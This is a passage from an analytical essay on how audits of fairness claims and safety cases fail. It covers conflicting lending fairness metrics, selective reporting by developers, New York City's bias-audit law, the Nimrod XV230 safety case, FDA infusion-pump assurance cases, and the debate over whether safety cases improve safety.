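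Whether the approval ratio is the right measure depends on what the lender owes its applicants, so no test can settle it. The four-fifths rule doesn't settle it either, because it comes from guidelines on employment, not lending, and the agency that enforces them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". On 16 October 2026 the commission submitted for White House review a rule that would withdraw parts of its guidelines. The withdrawn parts would probably include the guidance on identifying this kind of disadvantage, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

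Lending law has also changed. American regulators used to accept that a lender could discriminate through "disparate impact", meaning a neutral policy that harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this from its main rule on equal access to credit, with effect from 21 July (National Law Review, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact claims remain possible for loans secured on homes, and that state laws are unaffected. Two civil society organisations sued over the change in October, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

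If the lender's case defined fairness as compliance with federal lending rules, the standard for its personal loans dropped in July without any change to the model or the applicants it rejected. The auditor should therefore check whether the lender means "fair" or "lawful", and list changes in the law among the events that call for a new audit.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Some measures of fairness conflict because groups differ in their base rates, here the share of applicants who would repay a loan. Suppose an all-knowing observer could say who would repay:

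| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 480 (60%) | 96 (48%) |
| Approved | 400 (50%) | 80 (40%) |
| Approved and repay | 360 | 72 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Share of good payers whom the model approves | 75% | 75% |
| Share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves | 12.5% | 7.7% |

Applicants the model approves repay at the same rate in both groups, and applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in each. But group B's overall approval rate is lower, and applicants who would default are more likely to be approved if they are in group A.

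The lender could equalise the approval rates by approving 20 more people in group B. If half of them repaid, the share of approved applicants in group B who repay would fall to 82%, and the share of good payers who get a loan would rise to 85%. Those two measures, which had been equal across the groups, would then differ.

A better model would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. The approved applicants who repay can be counted in two ways, which must agree:

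approval rate × share of approved who repay = base rate × share of good payers approved

In group A, the share of applicants who are approved and repay is 0.45, which is both the approval rate times the share of approved applicants who repay (0.50 × 0.90) and the base rate times the share of repayers who are approved (0.60 × 0.75). If those two shares, 0.90 and 0.75, are the same in group B, the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's must equal the ratio of their base rates, 0.48/0.60, or 0.80. If would-be defaulters also have the same chance of approval in both groups, the ratio of approval rates must equal the ratio of default rates, 0.52/0.40, or 1.3. It can't be both, so all three measures can match only if the base rates are equal or the model never approves anyone who defaults. Even a perfect model would approve 60% of group A and 48% of group B, so it would fail a test of equal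 approval rates.

This kind of conflict led to a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending. Kaas and colleagues describe how the news organisation ProPublica called it discriminatory because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Others replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race. Both sides could be right about the figures. Kaas and colleagues object that the public can't see why the company that built COMPAS chose to satisfy some fairness measures and not others.

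Base rates also depend partly on how institutions behave. If a lender charged group B more interest, more people in group B would probably default, and the lender could cite those defaults to justify the higher charge. An auditor who accepts the base rates as given may be accepting the results of earlier unfairness.

### The applicants whom nobody lent to

A lender couldn't fill in that table, because it can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It knows that 360 of 400 borrowers in group A repaid, and 72 of 80 in group B. It has no outcomes for the other 400 applicants in A and 120 in B.

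The lender's records are therefore consistent with a wide range of values for the share of good payers whom the model approves. If all 120 rejected applicants in group B would have defaulted, the model approved every good payer in the group. If all of them would have repaid, it approved only 72 out of 192, or 37.5%. The records would be the same in both cases, and the model's prediction that these applicants would default is not evidence that they would have.

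The lender could estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid by approving a random sample of the people the model would reject. Suppose it lent to 40 such applicants in group B and 8 repaid. The repayment rate among everyone in group B whom the model would reject would then probably be between 9% and 36%, which would mean that the model approves between 63% and 87% of the group's good payers. That range is informative but too wide to show that the model treats good payers in both groups equally. The lender would also lose money on the 32 who defaulted and would have to wait for the loans to end.

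It would be cheaper to look up whether rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid their loans. But another lender had some reason to accept them, so they may be better risks than the other rejected applicants. They may also have been charged a different interest rate, which affects whether people repay.

### How a developer can pick a favourable result

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, discuss a practice known as "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or models that give the most flattering figures. A developer can do the same before the auditor arrives. From the same lending operation, it could produce any of these reports:

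| What the developer chooses | What it reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | 90% of borrowers in both groups repaid | The approval rates |
| The threshold | A ratio of 0.90 at a credit score of 600 | The live system requires 650, where the ratio is 0.80 |
| The sample | A ratio of 0.89 | 20 rejected applications from group B, which it classed as incomplete |
| The sample size | "No significant difference" among 100 applicants | The approval rates are still 50% and 40%, but the interval runs from 0.45 to 1.43 |

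The developer could also choose which period to report. If the true ratio were 0.75, the measured ratio would still reach 0.80 in about 25% of quarters with 1,000 applicants. A developer that reported the best of five such quarters would have about a 77% chance of passing.

A fairness measure can mislead even when it is chosen honestly. If a lender approved 95% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.84, which would pass comfortably. But the lender would reject 5% of group A and 20% of group B, so applicants in group B would be four times as likely to be rejected.

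These choices often leave traces. The number of applications in the report may not match the number received, the reporting period may start on an odd date, or the threshold may differ from the one used in deployment. A change of measure since the last report is also suspicious. The auditor can recalculate the result with other reasonable choices and publish the full range of results. If the result passes only with the developer's combination of choices, the claim has little support.

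Kaas and colleagues warn that a developer can also game the system itself, by selecting people from a group merely to meet a target. The lender could bring the ratio to 1.00 by approving 20 more people in group B at random. An auditor who looked only at approvals would see an improvement, even though some of those people couldn't repay their loans.

### What a cryptographic proof can add

A lender could use a cryptographic proof similar to FlashProve's to show that a fingerprinted model gives a ratio of at least 0.80 on a fingerprinted set of applicant records, without revealing the model or the records.

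The proof would cover only those inputs. If the lender dropped 20 rejected applications before taking the fingerprint, it could still obtain a valid proof of the 0.89. The proof also would not show that the labels are accurate, that the sample resembles next year's applicants, that the live system uses this model, or that the approval ratio is the right measure.

Formal verification can prove that a model has a property for every input, not just a sample. For example, it could prove that changing an applicant's group label never changes the decision. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues say that such methods can guarantee a fairness argument for the current state of the model, but are hard to scale. The property might also be too weak, because a model that never sees the group label would pass even if it relied on postcodes that reveal nearly the same information.

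The lender could guard against selective reporting by publishing a fingerprint of its measure, threshold and sampling rule before the quarter begins, as the pharmacy developer could with its test questions.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires fairness audits but leaves most of the choices to the companies. It covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or employees being considered for promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes testing for disparate impact.

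The audit consists mostly of ratios like the 0.80 in the lending case. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median. Employers don't have to cover age or disability, reach any particular ratio, or argue that the tool is fair. They also don't have to act on the results, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out, although a low ratio could help someone sue under state law.

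For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers an employer only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example by outweighing every other criterion. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does this. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might consider itself exempt, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers named "null compliance".

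It could be rational for an employer to hide a bad result, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. This may help explain why 96% of the 386 ratios in the audits the study collected were above 0.8. The published audits may come from employers with good results.

Gerchick and colleagues later analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which came from 44 reports. They found reports for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's 96%, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios.

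The ratios themselves were often unreliable:

- **Invented data.** The law allows test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. If the scores for every group come from the same random process, the ratios will tend to be close to 1 however biased the tool is.
- **Other employers' data.** Employers may rely on results pooled from many users of the same tool. A reader often can't tell whether any of the data came from the employer that published the audit.
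- **Several thresholds.** Some reports gave results for the same tool and data at more than one cut-off, without making clear which one mattered.
- **Inconsistent arithmetic.** The ratio should never exceed 1, because the group with the highest rate is the benchmark. In 54% of the audits at least one did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark.
- **Missing people.** In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Auditors could also leave out ratios for any group that made up less than 2% of the data.

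To see how much the missing people mattered, the researchers assumed that they all belonged to one group, then calculated that group's ratio twice, first as if the tool had selected none of them and then as if it had selected them all. Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. In the lending case, 50 extra applicants whose group was unknown would allow any ratio from 0.64 to 1.04. The assumption is deliberately extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, which is still a large share for audits that mostly looked favourable.

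Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

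The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that it had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that it had not received a significant number of complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they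 don't know that software rejected them. The low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

The Comptroller then repeated one of the department's checks. The department had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so they provide no evidence about the much larger number that had not.

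Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in how strictly the city enforces the law, but its account of the main figures matches DLA Piper's. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews and demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to look for unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had found.

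## How audits of safety cases fail, and whether they improve safety

Like the New York City officials who reviewed bias audits, people who check safety cases have missed plain problems, sometimes with far worse results. The manufacturer of the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, wrote most of the aircraft's safety case. The Ministry of Defence accepted it and an independent adviser signed it off, although nobody had properly assessed a fire hazard that killed a crew 18 months later.

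### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod aircraft XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds its crew received two warnings, including one of fire in the bomb bay. Six minutes after the first warning, another aircraft's crew saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil and gas conference, in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, that the fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

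Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry into the loss, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, run back along the aircraft and met a pipe carrying very hot air. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, points out that quite possibly nothing had broken. On the most likely account, the fuel valve and the hot pipe both worked as designed. An inspector looking for worn parts could have passed the aircraft, because the danger came from where the designers had put the pipe and the valve. A main purpose of a safety case is to find dangers of this kind.

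The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a project team at the ministry did the third. The technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

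In the summary of his review, Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the case got through:

1. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, which concerned a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe, was in both groups.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.
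3. QinetiQ sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical meeting. It later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
4. The project team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, signed off too. It hadn't read the reports carefully, and it had never properly appointed a safety adviser to audit the case.
5. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

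*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the safety case was handed over and signed off in a PowerPoint session one afternoon. Three organisations had nominally reviewed it, but the second and third relied on what the first told them in a meeting.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. His claim is well supported, because H73 was already on the list and the three organisations only had to finish assessing it. The safety case missed the route by which the fuel probably reached the hot pipe, but making the pipe safe would probably have prevented the fire whatever the route.

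### What an outsider could have noticed

The UK government's manual lists false statements in the safety case, each of which an auditor could have caught without a special theory of how the aircraft might catch fire.

| Statement in the safety case | The facts | A check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither | Look inside it |
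| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight | Ask a crew member |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts | Inspect an aircraft |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006 | Read the maintenance records |

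The last row can be checked with arithmetic alone. At one leak per million hours, the fleet would have to fly 26 million hours a year to have a leak every fortnight, which would take about 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. Perhaps the rate was meant to apply to each coupling separately, but if each aircraft had 100 couplings, 30 aircraft would still have had to fly continuously.

Testing the argument alone would not have caught these errors. Such a test can confirm that a suppression system would be a good reason to worry less about fire, but not that the system exists.

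The unfinished work was even easier to find. With 40% of the hazards open, an auditor who picked ten at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one that was open. This check doesn't depend on hindsight, but some of the others look more obvious now than they would have in 2004, when nobody knew which compartment mattered.

Other signs came from outside the document. In November 2004, four months before the case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been taken as a warning. Very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew that the safety case existed, and its full contents could be accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. An auditor who phoned the base would have learned that the people who flew and repaired the aircraft had played no part in the case.

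### How audits go wrong

Lord Cullen had already heard evidence of many similar faults at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector, Major Holden, told him that audits "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. Auditors checked whether the operator complied with its safety case, but seldom asked whether the case was sound. An audit like this is easy to recognise because its findings all concern documents, such as a missing signature or an old version number. In the pharmacy example, the auditor would confirm that the policy telling nurses to check answers was signed and up to date, but would never visit the ward at night to see whether nurses followed it.

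Some safety cases go wrong before the audit starts because everyone involved already assumes the system is safe. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so they gathered old design documents to confirm it. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because even 30 years without a fire of this kind would be compatible with a yearly chance of nearly 1 in 10 (0.905 to the power 30 is about 0.05). The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and 16 years without a fire would be compatible with a yearly chance of about 1 in 6.

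The safety engineer Tim Kelly calls one product of this attitude the "apologetic safety case". When engineers start the safety case after finalising the design, fixing a serious flaw would require an expensive redesign, so they look for reasons why the flaw is acceptable. An auditor can test for this by asking what the developer changed because of the safety case. If nothing changed, either the design was excellent from the start or nobody was seriously looking for problems.

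Dependence on the client is harder to see. QinetiQ hadn't written the case, so it passed the most obvious test of independence. But its customer was the project team, which wanted the case finished, and nobody had clarified QinetiQ's role. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", which could describe carelessness as well as a wish to please. Either way, an outsider would see much the same adviser, one who learns about the system from the author's slides, asks no awkward questions and has never refused to sign.

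The ministry has since changed who can reject a case. Under the UK government's manual, the Military Aviation Authority, set up after the review, examines and formally accepts the safety case reports for military aircraft. The owner of a case must also obtain independent assurance, and can choose any provider who is not unduly influenced by commercial, peer or rank pressure.

An audit can fail because the safety case is too long, even when everyone is honest. Haddon-Cave found that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices and give the documents a "thud factor", and he had seen argument diagrams that were yards long. Such documents tend to give trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, so a quick test is whether a reader can name the three worst hazards after an hour. Assessors at Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, say it is seldom possible or necessary to assess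 a whole case, so they sample the parts most likely to reveal weaknesses. Random sampling would have shown that the Nimrod case was unfinished, but finding hazard H73 quickly would have required targeted sampling.

Finally, an audit can find a problem without leading anyone to fix it. Pennington, who chaired the inquiry into the 2005 E. coli outbreak in South Wales, gives an example from food safety. In 1994 an independent inspector gave an abattoir 11 points out of 100 for hygiene, the worst score ever recorded in Britain. A recommendation to close it went to more senior officials, but it stayed open. The same inspector returned in April 2005 and found remarkably similar problems. That September, meat from a butcher the abattoir supplied infected 157 people, one of whom died. The usual sign of this failure is a finding that recurs in report after report, with no deadline and no one assigned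 to fix it.

### Infusion pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had more success with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients at a controlled rate. The pumps had persistent safety problems, including doses that were too large, too small or late. In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers include an assurance case when they apply to sell a new or modified pump. It had found that manufacturers could have corrected many of the design problems while checking and validating the design (FDA, 2014).

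RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, explains that every newly developed pump needs its own case. The guidance lists 56 possible hazards. The FDA (2014) first estimated that it would receive 31 applications a year and that manufacturers would spend 56 hours on each case, or about an hour per hazard. That might be enough time to write up an analysis an engineer has already done, but it is hardly enough to carry out the analysis.

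In August 2010, Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported that manufacturers' first attempts at assurance cases had not been particularly successful. The head of the FDA branch that reviewed them also said the new requirement was slowing applications, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

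The regulator then ran a pilot with 30 applications submitted between April 2010 and August 2012. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* gives the results:

| Outcome | Change the FDA attributes to assurance cases |
|---|---|
| Pumps cleared for sale | More |
| Applications withdrawn | Fewer |
| Time manufacturers took to answer the FDA's questions | Longer |
| Time the FDA took to review an application | No significant change |

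These results suggest that outside review changed what manufacturers did. They took longer to answer questions, perhaps because the questions exposed gaps that they had to fill, and more of them eventually got clearance. But the slower answers could also reflect more paperwork, and more clearances aren't necessarily an improvement if some of the pumps are unsafe. The FDA doesn't report the size of these changes or whether fewer patients were harmed.

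Even if harm fell, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the assurance cases, because in the same period the FDA also wrote to manufacturers about design faults, held a workshop, recommended extra tests in realistic conditions and inspected all 20 registered manufacturers. The FDA reports that inspection findings improved, but the inspections alone might explain that.

Whatever the method's merits, the FDA had two advantages over QinetiQ. Its reviewers didn't need the manufacturers' business, and a manufacturer that ignored their questions might not be able to sell its pump.

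Regulators with similar powers have exposed weak safety cases elsewhere. When ONR assessed the AP1000, an American reactor design, it found areas where the safety case for internal hazards lacked adequate claims, arguments and evidence. ONR later reported that the applicant recognised it had to review and reissue all of them.

A check of a safety case may even have caught the same kind of danger that an earlier check missed on the original Nimrod. According to a press report reposted on a pilots' forum under the heading *Nimrod MRA.4*, the ministry examined BAE Systems' safety case for the successor aircraft in September 2010 and found a potentially serious defect involving a hot air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line. If the report is accurate, officials found the defect before anyone died.

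### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Better auditors might not be enough if safety cases themselves encourage bad thinking. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued against relying on them. She had advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were suggesting that safety cases would solve America's offshore drilling problems. After studying them, she opposed basing US regulation on them.

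Leveson's first objection is confirmation bias. As she summarised it for a mailing list on system safety (Leveson, 2014, in *NYTimes*), people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it isn't. She said that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. In the same discussion (*NYTimes*, 2014), Andrew Rae restated a further step in her argument, that the regulator reads the author's case and adopts the author's way of thinking when it should act as an adversary.

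Leveson's alternative is to require developers to follow a specific process. She argued that this isn't subject to confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose what evidence to show the regulator.

Writing a safety case can also divert attention from safety itself. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. It cites the Nimrod as an example.

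Among the defenders who have replied, Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, civil aerospace's designated engineering representatives (DERs) don't suffer badly from it. DERs are engineers authorised by the American aviation regulator to approve designs on its behalf, and some of them work for the manufacturers. Ladkin's question is a fair challenge to the idea that closeness to the developer always ruins a reviewer's judgement. But DERs mostly check designs against detailed requirements, which is close to what Leveson recommends, so their record might support her argument as easily as refute it.

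Another contribution, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), accepts that a safety case regime might lead people to call unsafe systems safe more often, at least in the American oil industry, but objects to calling this confirmation bias. The name matters because it affects the remedy. Someone else can look for contrary evidence that safety case authors overlooked, but authors who notice it and leave it out to win approval need a reason to fear being caught.

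In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that producing a case free of it is extremely difficult or even impossible. The York researchers' rebuttal about timing is also weaker for frontier AI, where most developers do write the case at the end.

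Haddon-Cave saw how badly a safety case can fail and still called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would ask why hazards might make a system unsafe instead of trying to show that it is safe. He also wanted them to be short and to involve the people who operate and maintain the equipment. A new name alone seems unlikely to change much. Assigning someone to argue that the system is unsafe, as the external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did, addresses the authors' bias more directly.

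The Nimrod safety case illustrates Leveson's point about bias almost perfectly, since everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe. But Haddon-Cave also found that the work had become a box-ticking exercise, which suggests that people can also follow a required process without thinking. No one yet knows enough about the hazards of frontier AI to write such a process with much confidence. Leveson's criticism is therefore a better reason to have hostile reviewers examine safety cases for AI than to abandon them.

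### What research has measured

By 2020, nobody had shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and his York colleagues have spent their careers developing the method, but that year they found little serious research into whether safety cases are worth their cost, and called the evidence for their value poor.

The main study the York researchers found, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, identified seven claims about assurance cases, for example that they organise information better than conventional methods. It relied on published literature, which included very little systematic measurement, and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Other work described big projects that had used safety cases successfully, but the York researchers regard these accounts as little more than detailed anecdotes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software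 Systems* (2018) says little was known even about what safety experts thought of the benefits and difficulties.

The two examples above don't supply the missing evidence. The FDA measured how applications progressed, and the Nimrod crash is a single accident. Inquiries examine safety cases after accidents, so they miss any case that prevented one, for example by leading an engineer to move a pipe in time. A list of disasters can therefore show how safety cases fail, but not how often.

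Serious accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison. Suppose 1 oil platform in 100 has a serious accident each year, and safety cases halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 platform-years with safety cases and as many without, or 470 platforms in each group for ten years. The groups would have to be alike in every other way, but countries usually introduce safety cases after a disaster, when they are changing much else. The York researchers add that companies rarely publish their cases or share data, and that no manager is likely to pay for assuring the same system twice.

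Most other safety activities also lack evidence that they work, so the lack of evidence for safety cases isn't a reason to prefer an untested alternative. The York researchers think the useful question is whether, and in which settings, safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed standards for one type of product. They are sure that safety cases have some effect, because the money spent on them usually comes out of other safety work, which means that safety cases probably do harm if they do no good.

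Auditors' performance would be easier to measure than accidents. Researchers could plant known faults in safety cases and count how many the auditors find. If auditors found 12 of 20 planted faults, the true detection rate would probably be between 36% and 81%, so even this test would need to be fairly large. It would also favour auditors who are good at finding the kinds of fault researchers think to plant. The York researchers suggest starting by observing how engineers write and use safety cases now. This might show, for instance, whether writing the argument helps engineers understand their system better, a benefit that could disappear if software wrote it for them.
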